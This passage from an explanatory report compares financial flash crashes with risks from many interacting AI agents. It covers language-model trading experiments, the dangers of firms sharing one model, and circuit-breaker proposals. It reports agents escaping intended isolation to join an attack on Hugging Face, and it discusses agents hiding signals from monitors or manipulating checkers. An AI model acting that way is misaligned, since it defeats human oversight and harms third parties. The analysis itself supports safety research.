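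With a typical error of 20.7, the price in the human markets must have reached at least 34 at some point, about two and a half times the share's value. Even the worst model had a much smaller error.

The experiment was unusually easy for a language model, however. The value of the share follows from one division (0.70 / 0.05), and versions of this experiment have been in the economics literature since 1988, so the models had probably seen the answer explained. Nobody can calculate the value of a real company this way. The results show that models don't bid prices far above a share's value when they know that value, but they are much weaker evidence of how models trade when the value is unknown.

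Copies of the two models that priced the share best ended with more similar amounts of money than copies of the other four did. This uniformity is harmless when the copies' shared estimate is right. Mixing the models did not reliably prevent bubbles, since one of the three mixed markets had one.

All six models date from 2022 to 2024. A model released in 2026 might not keep the price near 14, although the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o suggests that newer models would do at least as well.

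### Traders that follow instructions

Language models may keep using a trading strategy that loses money, according to *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025), whereas people usually change theirs eventually. Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock exchange for language models, with an order book, dividends and partially filled orders. Trading takes place in rounds because language models respond too slowly to trade continuously, and the software shuffles the sequence in which agents act so that none is always first.

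Each agent receives a short description of its role, such as value investor, momentum trader (a trend follower) or market maker. One agent's instructions described it only as a speculator who tried to profit from market inefficiencies. The agent calculated that a share with an expected dividend of $1.40 was worth $28 at a 5% interest rate, saw that the price was $29, and offered to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50.

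Lopez-Lira found that the agents kept to their assigned roles even when this lost them money. They took account of prices and dividends, but they treated their instructions as the goal rather than as a way to make a profit. Some mixes of roles produced market prices close to the share's value, while others produced bubbles or prices that reacted too slowly to news.

The people who write trading agents' instructions can make a market more or less stable. Agents told to invest for value that keep buying as the price falls would steady a market better than nervous people do, while agents told to follow trends that keep selling would make the fall worse. A broker that offered thousands of customers the same ready-made trading prompt could unintentionally make their agents trade alike. Lopez-Lira also warns that agents built on similar models might respond in the same way to particular market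 conditions, but the simulation doesn't measure the size of this effect.

### Many traders, one model

Monoculture is the reliance of many actors on the same or closely related models. The experiments on herding do not study this risk. Hansen and Lee say so explicitly, and each of their traders had a separate private signal. If a thousand agents read the same headline and interpret it with the same model, they can all sell without copying one another.

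*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study of a prediction market, where people or programs bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Ten language-model forecasters in the study were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. Developers had tuned these models to give answers people prefer, as they do with most commercial chatbots.

A standard formula shows what such a figure implies. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, the average of n forecasters is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

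n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones if the correlation between their errors, r, is about 0.68. At that correlation, even 1,000 forecasters are equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones, because averaging removes only the error they don't share. Markets normally benefit from having many participants, but adding more forecasters like these hardly helps.

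Trading agents may behave alike even if they use models from different companies. Wang and Saxena also cite research that found correlated errors across different models, and a study in which eight models made similar stock-price predictions. Another study, by Ross and colleagues, found that language-model traders mispriced assets together when they read the same misleading commentary, and that more capable models acted more alike. Newer models might therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain.

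Identical models did make different choices in the fund experiment, but only when the best choice depended on a guess about the others. They agreed completely when the fund's prospects were clearly good or bad. Copies of a model are probably most alike when the information they share seems to have an obvious meaning, and their agreement becomes dangerous if that information is wrong.

### Fake news and missing limits

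Wang and Saxena gave three models from 2026 (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) a position in a share and showed each a fake headline. All three sold everything. They also did so when shown the fake press release that fooled human investors in 2000 and cut the value of the US company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

The researchers then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that traded the way the models had. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. In a separate test without a fake headline, they simulated a crash about the size of the one in May 2010. Adding 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened it from 9.2% to 17.3%.

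The trading pause that US exchanges apply to individual large stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs with the fake headline. A burst of selling might end within the 15 seconds that must pass before a pause begins. Two controls outside the language model prevented the crash and the extra fall. One froze orders automatically without waiting for the model to respond, and the other set a hard limit on losses.

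The simulation makes a crash more likely than it might be in practice. Every agent sold its whole position in a single order, and all the orders arrived in the same decision cycle. A large fund would normally use an execution algorithm to spread a sale over time, and its agents would check the news at different times. The simulation is better evidence for the value of simple limits outside the model than for how often such crashes would occur.

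Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 academic designs for language-model trading agents. In most of them, several agents play the roles of analyst, researcher, manager and trader. None of the papers describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model, and none describes both recording where information came from and checking it against a second source before acting. Twelve of the 15 designs scored zero on at least one of four measures of how well an agent copes with market stress.

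Seven of the designs have published code, and none of it enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. Four lack a component that their paper or documentation describes, and in one of these the missing component is the agent meant to manage risk.

These are research projects, and none of the published code can send orders to an exchange. A firm that wanted to trade with it would have to add that ability and could add limits at the same time. Wang and Saxena reply that builders copy the published designs, the most popular of which has more than 100,000 stars (bookmarks from users) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The ratings also depend heavily on judgement. When the researchers had a language model rate the same designs, it disagreed with them on 53% of the individual ratings.

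Knight Capital had a position limit, but it did not block orders. An agent whose limits exist only in its instructions has a similar weakness, because an agent that misreads the news can also misjudge whether a limit applies.

### What firms use now

Large financial firms do not yet seem to let language models trade freely. The best evidence is a Bank of England and FCA survey published on 26 October 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), reports that 86% of the 196 firms used some form of AI and that generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems they reported. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put foundation models, a closely related category, at 17% of uses two years earlier.

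Of the 105 firms that gave more detailed answers, 80% said they had deployed AI agents. Most of these agents only make recommendations. Business Quarter reports how many firms had agents at each higher level of independence.

| Type of agent | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supports decisions that people control | 80% |
| Takes actions within set restrictions | 46% |
| Has conditional autonomy | 22% |
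| Has broad autonomy | 2% |

Fewer than 10% of surveyed firms expected to use agents for decisions such as executing trades or making payments, even counting planned agents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the participating firms rather than the whole sector, and that the group of firms and the questions had changed since 2024.

The survey also measured how much firms depend on the same suppliers. The three largest providers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of the relationships that firms reported with such providers. For cloud computing, the top three accounted for 79%. This concentration matters most if models from the same provider make the same mistakes, which the survey did not test. Most firms had not tested their plans for leaving a provider, so they might struggle to switch quickly if a model proved faulty.

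Individual investors may be moving faster than the firms in the survey. Wang and Saxena cite a figure from Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, that agents could trade in more than 150,000 of its accounts by September 2026. This count does not measure how much money the accounts hold or how often they trade. Together, small accounts could still affect the market for a thinly traded share, especially if their agents use the same model and news feed.

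### Official warnings in November 2026

Three official assessments appeared within two weeks. On 12 November, Jakubowski reported that Jonathan Hall, of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, had warned about trading agents and larger price swings.

Four days later, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a speech in Milan. According to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, he said that reliance on AI models in trading could lead to herd-like behaviour and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets. He also worried that agents acting for bank customers could speed up bank runs, even if the agents were legitimate and did what their owners wanted.

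The fund experiment partly supports that last concern. Anand and colleagues say their game also applies to bank runs, and the Q-learning programs caused runs on sound funds. But a bank customer's agent would more likely be a language model, and the language models kept their money in sound funds. They became unpredictable only when the fund's prospects were middling and the best choice depended on what the other agents did. The experiment did not test speed, which was Barr's main worry about bank customers' agents.

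The Financial Policy Committee gave its own view in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. The summary says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". It relates this difficulty mainly to cyber attacks, operational failures and dependence on common providers, rather than to trading.

Business Quarter reports that the committee thinks firms still make only limited use of AI agents in important financial functions. The committee wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. It also warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond, even if each agent worked as intended.

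### Project Logos

Central banks are also running experiments. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks, is building a simulated financial market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes how language-model agents act as portfolio managers in this market, deciding how to divide money among investments. The project was still under way in November 2026.

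The researchers will compare language-model managers with managers that follow fixed rules under the same conditions. They want to see how the models interpret information and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden said the aim was to learn "which aspects of agent design could drive herding behaviour".

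This project could fill the main gap in the earlier experiments if the researchers vary how many managers share a model, a prompt or a source of news. The managers choose portfolios rather than quote prices, so the researchers will probably learn more about crowding like that of August 2007 than about whether market makers would stay in a falling market.

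## What the cases share and which lessons reach other AI agents

The table compares the seven market episodes. Where investigators never settled a point, it gives the likeliest account.

| Episode | Trigger | Feedback loop | Why programs or firms acted alike | Time scale | What stopped it | What recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative funds, August 2007 | Probably the rapid sale of one or more large portfolios | Losses made funds sell shares that other funds also held | Similar holdings, risk models and borrowing limits | Three days | Probably an end to the selling | Most prices, but not the losses of funds that had sold |
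| Flash Crash, May 2010 | A $4.1 billion automated futures sale | Heavier trading sped up the sale, and falling prices drove buyers away | Reactions to the same prices, and similar automatic stops | About half an hour | Probably a five-second pause in futures, then returning buyers | The indexes, within minutes |
| Mini flash crashes, 2006–2011 | Mostly a large order or a thin order book | Often none | Possibly a small number of simple strategies | Under 1.5 seconds | The end of the order, or better prices elsewhere | Many prices, but far from all |
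| Knight Capital, August 2012 | New code missing from one of eight servers | None between firms | One faulty program made all the orders | 45 minutes | Knight stopped its router | Not Knight's $460 million |
| US Treasuries, October 2014 | Unknown | Programs bought as the price rose, while sellers offered less | Firms cut their orders at the same time | Twelve minutes | Possibly large sell orders coming into view | Most of the price move |
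| Exchange-traded funds, August 2015 | Worry about global growth | Unreliable prices and trading halts kept arbitrageurs away | Reliance on the same late prices | Minutes to about an hour | Shares opened and arbitrageurs returned | Most fund prices |
| Crypto, October 2025 | A tariff announcement | Forced sales lowered prices and set off more forced sales | High leverage and automatic liquidation rules | About an hour for most of it | Probably a shortage of positions left to liquidate | About half of bitcoin's fall, and then it fell again |

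### Patterns and exceptions

Most of the triggers were ordinary business. A mutual fund company hedged its shares, a technician installed software, and somebody probably sold a portfolio to raise cash. The exceptions are August 2015 and October 2025, when investors had bad news to react to, although the news does not explain why a fund would trade 30% below the value of its holdings. In October 2014, the two purchases just before the price jumped were of a size that usually had little effect on the price, so a supervisor looking for unusual orders would probably have ignored them.

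Most of the programs also did what their owners intended. Knight's router is the clear exception, and the only case in which fixing one program would have prevented the whole episode.

In every episode, one side of the market had a large volume of orders, more than the traders on the other side were willing or able to handle in the time available. Speed is not a common factor, since the episodes lasted anywhere from 25 milliseconds to three days.

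Prices usually recovered, which suggests they had moved too far. But this pattern partly reflects how people choose examples, because a sudden fall that reverses gets called a flash crash, while one that lasts looks like a response to news. Recovery also did little for anyone who had sold at the bottom, such as the funds that cut their positions in August 2007.

Because all seven cases are failures, they are good evidence of how interacting programs can fail but poor evidence of how often they will. Thin order books and crowded positions also occur on days when nothing goes wrong, and few studies have counted those days.

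### Testing agents one at a time

The mutual fund's algorithm and most of the programs that stopped trading that afternoon would each have passed a test run in isolation. Testing programs separately can miss failures that arise when they interact. This lesson depends only on interaction, so it should also apply to learning and language-model agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that developers still test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact.

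Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) make the same point about security in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*: "Individually safe agents can compose into unsafe systems." They add that coordination can be hard to detect even for someone who reads every message, because agents could hide signals in innocent-looking text. Markets have a milder version of this problem, since even a full record of futures trades did not settle the cause of the Flash Crash.

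Replaying past disasters may not work well as a way to test language models together. Wang and Saxena showed models the false report that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 28% of its decisions when the post named Barack Obama, and most of its other answers mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", it sold in 96%. The model seems to have remembered the event rather than judged the claim. Similarly, an agent may handle a replay of the May 2010 flash crash well only because it has read about the crash.

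Agents outside finance can also talk to each other directly, whereas the trading programs in these episodes affected one another mainly through orders and prices. OpenAI had meant to keep some 1,200 AI agents isolated, but about 700 of them found a shared message board and then joined a multi-day attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. Developers therefore can't assume that agents they intend to isolate will stay isolated.

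### Similar agents make the same mistakes

Similarity among agents can do harm even when they don't follow fixed rules or act quickly. The managers of the look-alike funds of August 2007 had whole evenings to decide what to sell. Language-model agents may be more alike than those funds were. Hammond and colleagues warn that a vast number of seemingly diverse agents could end up running on a few leading models.

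Using several models only sometimes keeps agents from selling together. Wang and Saxena tested each of three models three times on 108 market situations. When the situation included a false report that regulators were investigating the company, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases. When it included the altered Associated Press post or a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, but Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions. Its stated reason was usually that the news needed confirmation. In a market with all three models, some agents would have kept their shares after those two reports, but few would have after the false report of an investigation.

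### Feedback without speed

A feedback loop needs agents that respond to each other, but they don't have to be fast. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes two Amazon booksellers whose programs each repriced a biology textbook about once a day. One seller set its price at 0.9963 times the other's, to undercut it slightly. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's, perhaps because it did not own the book and planned to buy a copy from the first seller if it got an order.

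Each full cycle multiplied the price by 0.9963 × 1.270589, or about 1.266. At that rate, a $100 book would take between seven and eight weeks to reach $23,698,655.93, the price one seller eventually asked. The price grows without limit whenever the product of the two multipliers is above 1, so any markup over about 0.37% by the second seller would have been enough. Each seller's rule was reasonable on its own, so neither could have found the problem by checking only its own rule.

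*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to shopping agents. Suppose 1,000 of them buy from two shops that both charge $10. Shop A cuts its price to $9.90, and all 1,000 switch to it. Shop A runs short of stock and raises its price to $10.50, so they all move to shop B, which soon runs short too. If each agent checked prices once a day at a random time, only about 42 would arrive in the first hour, and shop A could adjust gradually. The damage comes from all the agents responding at once. Better agents would not necessarily avoid it, because their owners want them to buy at the lowest price.

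An agent's speed still matters relative to how quickly others can respond. *TradingAgents*, the most popular of the academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, takes more than 240 seconds to make a decision even in its fastest configuration, while a high-frequency trading program takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Yet agents with this four-minute cycle caused crashes in a simulated market.

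In that market, the asset is worth $100, and other traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that value. If 400 agents each sell 300 shares over one four-minute cycle, they sell 500 shares a second, and the price must fall about $6 before the buyers can match them. If the same agents spread their sales over an hour, they would sell about 33 shares a second, and a fall of around 40 cents would be enough. Outside finance, the agents' combined demand might be compared with how fast a warehouse can restock or a hospital can call in staff.

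### Supervision by people

The lesson that people can't react in time applies less to language-model agents than to high-frequency traders, because language-model agents are slower. A person could, in principle, review a decision that takes an agent four minutes. But reviewing decisions would become impractical with thousands of agents, and agents may get much faster.

More time would not have solved the problem in several of the market cases. Knight's staff had 45 minutes and did not understand what was wrong. The fund managers of August 2007 had days, but they could not see what other funds held. People overseeing other AI agents also need a way to limit damage before they can explain it, such as a hard cap on what an agent can spend or send.

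Slow agents in fast-moving environments also need such limits, and the limits must work without the agents because they can't rely on their own judgement in an emergency. Wang and Saxena point out that an agent that needs minutes to think will act on old prices and apply its loss limits late.

Chiodo and Müller make a similar proposal for algorithms in general, which they compare to the rods that drop automatically into a nuclear reactor when the reaction speeds up. In their example, a shutoff at $1 million of trades a minute could have saved Knight. The principle is sound, but that threshold is much too low for a firm of Knight's size, because ordinary business would have set it off constantly. A mismatch between the router's orders and the customers' orders would have been a better trigger. Choosing a threshold for a general-purpose AI agent will be harder, since its normal activity varies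 much more.

### Precautions that hurt others

When market makers withdrew in May 2010 and August 2015, each had good reasons, but together they left sellers with almost nobody to trade with. This kind of withdrawal happens when agents are free to stop, face the same danger, and supply something that others need, whether or not they act quickly or follow fixed rules.

Suppose a hospital buys supplies through agents run by ten suppliers. Each agent stops quoting prices when demand looks abnormal, so that a person can check for fraud. In an epidemic, all ten might stop on the same morning. Learning agents could start doing this without instructions if they lose money whenever demand surges.

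Chiodo and Müller argue that a dangerous interaction can be dampened if only one of the parties has a working shutoff. The booksellers' spiral ended this way, when one of them switched off its pricing program. But a loop between two agents is a special case. In a market with many sellers and few buyers, a buyer that shuts down makes things worse.

Developers can't prevent failures that build up across many agents just by improving their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that these failures will require "system-level interventions that no single party can implement alone". It cites tests by Microsoft that identified risks that appear only at the network level, including false information spreading from agent to agent. A simple version of this problem occurred in August 2015, when many trading programs relied on out-of-date prices.

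### Lessons that depend on fixed rules

Some of the most reassuring lessons apply mainly to programs that follow fixed rules. Engineers could have found Knight's fault with one test order because the router would have made the same mistake every time. They can also calculate how a 9% volume target behaves under different conditions. But a learning agent may behave differently next month, especially if the agents around it are learning too.

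Hammond and colleagues note that a single Q-learning program will settle on the best strategy under fairly modest conditions, but several learning together may cycle and never settle. They also describe models in which behaviour becomes chaotic as more agents join, so tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. They know of no such chaos among today's leading AI systems.

They also describe a problem with automated bidding in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding what the item is worth to you is the best strategy in such an auction, whatever others do. But bidding programs that learn from each other's behaviour can fail to settle on this strategy. A rule that works well for people who understand it may therefore need testing again with learning agents.

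To limit such instability, Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses, stagger updates to AI models, or make systems return to an earlier strategy when their behaviour crosses a threshold. Staggered updates could help with shared errors like those of August 2007. Returning to an earlier strategy needs more care, because Knight's return to its previous code made the fault worse. An earlier strategy is safe only if the conditions it was made for still hold, and those conditions can change as other agents learn.

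### How AI-risk papers use the Flash Crash

Papers on AI risk often cite the Flash Crash, but some keep closer to the evidence than others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* is careful to say that investigators implicated algorithmic trading as a contributor, that no language models were involved, and that the loss of about $1 trillion in share value was temporary. It describes the new danger as fast feedback loops outside high-frequency trading.

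Hammond and colleagues use the crash as their main example of a feedback loop, which fits the regulators' account. They correctly say that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, but they attribute the jump in trading volume to these traders. In the futures market, the high-frequency accounts' share of volume fell that day, so other traders' volume grew proportionally more. Hammond and colleagues also expect systems with more fast-moving agents to be less stable. That is plausible, but August 2007 shows that slow systems can fail in much the same way, and it is a better example of the shared-model problem they worry about.

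Chiodo and Müller depart further from the evidence. They say Navinder Sarao's spoofing partly triggered the crash and that high-frequency programs mistook his orders for a significant market movement. They do not mention the mutual fund's sale, and Sarao had switched off his program before the steepest part of the fall. Their figure of about 9% for the plunge includes losses from earlier in the day.

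Knight is a poor example of their main idea, that algorithms which are safe alone can be dangerous when they interact. They describe it as a few algorithms within one firm interacting in an unintended way. This is partly fair, because the rest of Knight's system did not notify the router that orders were complete, but the router was also faulty on its own. They also quote Johnson and colleagues on "crowds" of predatory algorithms, an explanation of mini flash crashes that later studies mostly reject.

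Chiodo and Müller base their case for regulation on counting pairs. N systems form N × (N − 1) / 2 pairs, so 20 systems form 190 and 10 form only 45. They conclude that dealing with 70% of systems would deal with 91% of the collisions, because only 9% of pairs would then consist of two systems not dealt with. This assumes that every pair is equally dangerous. In the Treasury market in 2014, ten principal trading firms did almost all of the cash trading by such firms, so a register of all the others would have missed most of that trading. Chiodo and Müller's proposal to start with the largest systems makes more sense than their arithmetic.

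Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, in which small disruptions slowly weaken society's ability to cope until one event causes a catastrophe. The crash took minutes, but it followed a years-long move to automated trading. Chin acknowledges that nobody lost their life or their autonomy.

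The comparison holds for the first half of the scenario. Over the years, trading firms with no duty to stay in the market had replaced specialists who had duties, and few people noticed what this could mean until the market was under stress. But crashes also happened when people were the market makers, as in October 1987, so the replacement may have changed the form of the crash more than its likelihood.

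The second half does not fit, because in a gradual loss of control people become unable to reverse what has happened. After the Flash Crash, prices recovered the same afternoon, exchanges cancelled the worst trades, and regulators introduced new controls on individual shares within months. Chin's example of the risk is an economy in which AI takes over so much work that people can no longer afford to live, and a half-hour fall in share prices offers little evidence about that.

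## Where finance is a misleading model

Financial markets have protections that are mostly missing where AI agents buy supplies, write code or answer customers, so someone judging only from finance could underestimate how badly agents might fail elsewhere. They could also overestimate it, because high speed and borrowed money make markets unusually fragile.

| Feature of financial markets | Compared with other settings, finance looks | Limits of the contrast |
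|---|---|---|
| A public price | Safer | A price can also spread trouble between strangers, as in August 2007 |
| Venues that can halt everyone | Safer | A halt in one market can hurt the markets linked to it |
| Registered, liable firms with capital and records | Safer | Many crypto traders are pseudonymous |
| Few possible actions | Safer | Ordinary orders can still add up to a crash |
| Trades that exchanges can cancel | Safer | Exchanges cancel only the worst ones |
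| An underlying value | Safer | Prices don't return after real bad news |
| Millisecond speed | More dangerous | The funds of August 2007 failed over days |
| Leverage | More dangerous | Only two of the seven episodes depended heavily on it |

### A price that everyone can see

A share price combines the orders of thousands of traders into one number. When it falls sharply, people notice within seconds, and a rule can halt trading automatically. Other groups of agents rarely have such a number. Suppose coding agents at 500 companies all install the same free software package, which contains a security flaw. No figure rises or falls as the package spreads, and each company sees only its own code. The flaw may go unnoticed for months, until an attacker uses it.

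A public signal doesn't always help, because agents can all respond to it in the same way. Chiodo and Müller imagine electricity companies that remotely switch on their customers' car chargers and appliances at night, when demand is low and power is cheap. If each company independently picks 2 a.m., all the devices start together. A million chargers drawing 7 kilowatts each would add 7 gigawatts, roughly the output of seven large power stations. British grid operators can prepare for the surge when viewers put the kettle on after a popular television programme because they know the broadcast schedule, but nobody publishes a schedule of what many separate software agents will do.

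### Someone who can stop everyone

US exchanges can pause trading in a share on every venue at once. Suppose 1,000 retailers use customer-service agents built on the same model, and an update makes the agents promise refunds that the retailers don't offer. Each retailer can switch off its own agent, but no authority can switch off all of them.

For AI agents, the closest equivalent to an exchange is the company that supplies the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all relied on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. This concentration makes shared mistakes more likely, but it also makes a halt more feasible, because three suppliers could in principle stop most of these agents. However, a halt would stop agents that were doing useful work too, and the suppliers couldn't stop agents whose owners run a freely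 downloadable model on their own computers.

### Owners who must answer for mistakes

After Knight Capital's failure, the SEC could identify the firm, examine its internal e-mails and fine it. Investigators would often know much less about an agent outside finance. Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 agents and found that most do not, by default, tell users or other people they deal with that they are AI. Developers had published no information for 135 of the index's 240 safety-related entries, and had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents, though some may have run tests without publishing them.

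Owners can be liable outside finance too. Aldridge and Krawciw discuss a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot. That case involved one company and its own customer. Responsibility would be harder to assign if a customer's agent misread the airline's agent and a third company's agent made the payment. Another difference is that futures traders must post margin before they trade, whereas someone who runs a purchasing agent from a laptop may be unable to pay for the damage it causes.

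Oversight of AI agents is also weaker inside finance than its rules suggest. Aldridge and Krawciw report that 88% of finance professionals in a LinkedIn poll had no working governance framework for such agents. The respondents volunteered, so this is weak evidence. Regulatory filings provide stronger evidence. Of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI, only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it.

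### Few actions, and some that people can undo

A trading program can do little except buy, sell and cancel, so limits on price, order size and total position can prevent most of the harm it could cause, while a coding agent can delete files, change passwords, publish code and send messages. The same command may remove a temporary file or a customer database, depending on one word in it, and a numerical limit can't distinguish the two.

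Exchanges can also cancel a trade because its price was too far from a reference price, without deciding who was at fault. Some mistakes outside finance are reversible too. A supplier may take back goods that a purchasing agent ordered by accident, and a programmer can restore deleted files from a backup. But nobody can recall a customer list that an agent has sent to a stranger.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tools for undoing agents' actions and suggests that some reversals could depend on an auditor certifying, for example, that the agent had been misled by a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. That would take much longer than comparing two prices, and other agents might act on the result of the original action before the auditor finished.

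### A value to return to

When a share falls by 20% without any news, the company is worth as much as it was before, so anyone who notices that the price is too low can profit by buying the share.

Suppose customer-service agents share a database of past answers, and one agent wrongly records that a warranty lasts five years instead of two. Other agents repeat the answer, and each repetition is saved to the database, which makes the error look better supported. Nobody earns money by correcting it, so it may last until a customer makes a claim.

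### Speed and leverage

Most agents outside finance work more slowly than trading programs and spend money their owners already have. An agent that wastes a $10,000 office budget loses only that money, and the loss doesn't force other agents to sell anything. Most agents therefore lack the conditions that produced the forced-selling spirals of August 2007 and October 2025. Prices also connect traders who have never heard of each other, whereas coding agents at two companies may have no effect on each other.

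Using finance as a model probably leads people to overestimate how fast a failure would spread among agents outside finance, and to underestimate how long it could go unnoticed and how hard it would be to repair.

### Three defences of the comparison

Some markets have few of these protections. The crypto exchanges of October 2025 had pseudonymous customers and no way to halt trading on all exchanges at once, so they resemble a loosely governed population of AI agents more closely than the stock market does. But crypto traders still had public prices, a short list of possible actions and, on Hyperliquid, a public record of every forced trade. The episode shows what can happen without a common halt, but offers little evidence about agents that have no price to watch.

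Another defence of finance as a model is that many of its rules, including the US trading halts, came from crashes. AI agents may now be where markets were before those crashes, which would make the history of finance a better guide than its current rules. However, learning from accidents works only if the early ones are recoverable. Most share prices recovered within the hour in the flash crash of May 2010, but a leak of millions of medical records could not be undone.

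Crashes also get more attention than the benefits of automation. Automated quoting made trading in large companies' shares slightly cheaper, and few people outside the industry noticed. The public record of AI agents will probably have the same bias, since nobody files an incident report when an agent correctly answers 10,000 routine questions. Anyone who copies financial rules for AI agents should count these gains. If an agent saves each of a million customers $1 a month, a rule that halves its use costs them $6 million a year, and is worthwhile only if the failures it prevents would cost more.

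### Building a market around the agents

If agents lack the protections of a market, people could try to build those protections. Two papers by overlapping teams, mostly from Google DeepMind, propose ways to do this. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. The more permeable this economy is, the more events inside it can affect the outside world, and the reverse. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people design something else. They suggest, among other things, giving agents a separate currency, with supervised exchange into ordinary money, so that a crash inside would do less damage outside.

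Isolating an agent makes it less useful, because an agent that can't place real orders can't buy anything. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this the leakage problem. They propose that people check agents' output before it affects real systems, but acknowledge that highly capable agents might overwhelm or manipulate the checkers. Isolation can also fail, as it did with the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

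#### The price

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes auctions that would create real prices. Suppose two people have equal budgets in the agent currency, and their assistants want the same holiday flat. The assistants bid, and the one that gives way receives a payment it can use for something its owner cares about more. Such prices would show when flats, data or computing time were scarce. They would not reveal a security flaw or a false answer, because nobody bids for those.

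*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes circuit breakers based on measures of activity instead. They could respond to a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an abnormal share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The response could range from higher fees or slower access for particular agents to a pause in all non-essential activity. The triggers resemble trading volume more than price, and activity also rises for good reasons, such as holiday shopping.

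Tomašev and colleagues would keep some of the triggers for halts secret, because agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them. Secrecy would also remove the incentive to rush to act before a known threshold is reached. But in May 2010 some firms stopped trading partly because they could not predict which trades the exchanges would cancel. Owners who can't predict when a halt will happen might likewise withdraw their agents when others need them most.

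A small fee on each interaction needs no trigger. At a tenth of a cent per request, an assistant that sends 200 requests to plan a trip would cost its owner 20 cents, while one that sends a million to probe for weaknesses would cost $1,000. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea from proposals to tax financial transactions, and caution that it has downsides. For example, an agent sending many requests for a good reason, such as comparing prices, would pay the same rate.

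#### The venue

An agent channel could do part of an exchange's job by letting a service pause its dealings with agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes the channel as a separate entrance through which a digital service, such as a payment company, deals with agents. If a malicious program were spreading from one language model to another, the service could temporarily close this entrance while human customers carried on as usual. Agents might pretend to be human to avoid the agent entrance, so the service could set stricter limits on how many requests the human entrance accepts. But each service would control only its own entrance, so a halt would be like a pause on one exchange while the others stayed open.

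Stopping an agent may also leave the tasks it has passed on running. If a purchasing agent has asked five others to find suppliers, switching it off doesn't stop them. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore calls for tracking every task an agent has passed on.

The rules for restarting also differ, since most stock market halts end after a set time, but Tomašev and colleagues would let AI agents resume full operation only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. That is safer if the diagnosis comes quickly, but it can be slow, and researchers still disagree about the cause of the Flash Crash.

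#### The audit trail

To reconstruct what happened, investigators need to know which agent did what and for whom. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests attaching identifiers to agents' outputs, and notes that a service could refuse requests without certain guarantees. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as one chat session, because thousands of copies of a model may be doing different things. They think identifiers are most warranted where agents could have a large impact, such as by making payments or contacting people.

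An agent's identifier works like a car's number plate only if someone can trace it to an owner. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes admitting agents to the market only after each is tied to its owner's verified legal identity, including agents created by other agents. It also proposes a tamper-proof log of their decisions. If the identifier also named the model, regulators could find the agents running on a faulty model.

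Identifiers for agents reduce anonymity, including for whistleblowers, and attackers could use them to find valuable targets. Certificates that vouch for an agent's behaviour may also mislead. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites the privacy certifier TRUSTe, which often did not do the checks it claimed to do. One researcher found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without. This is a problem for the hope in *Distributional AGI Safety* that customers will pay more for certified agents, which would help careful agents compete with careless ones despite safety checks that make them slower and more expensive.

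Someone also has to run the register, the log and the halts. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful group, or the agents themselves, could capture such a central system and use it against others.

### What has been tested

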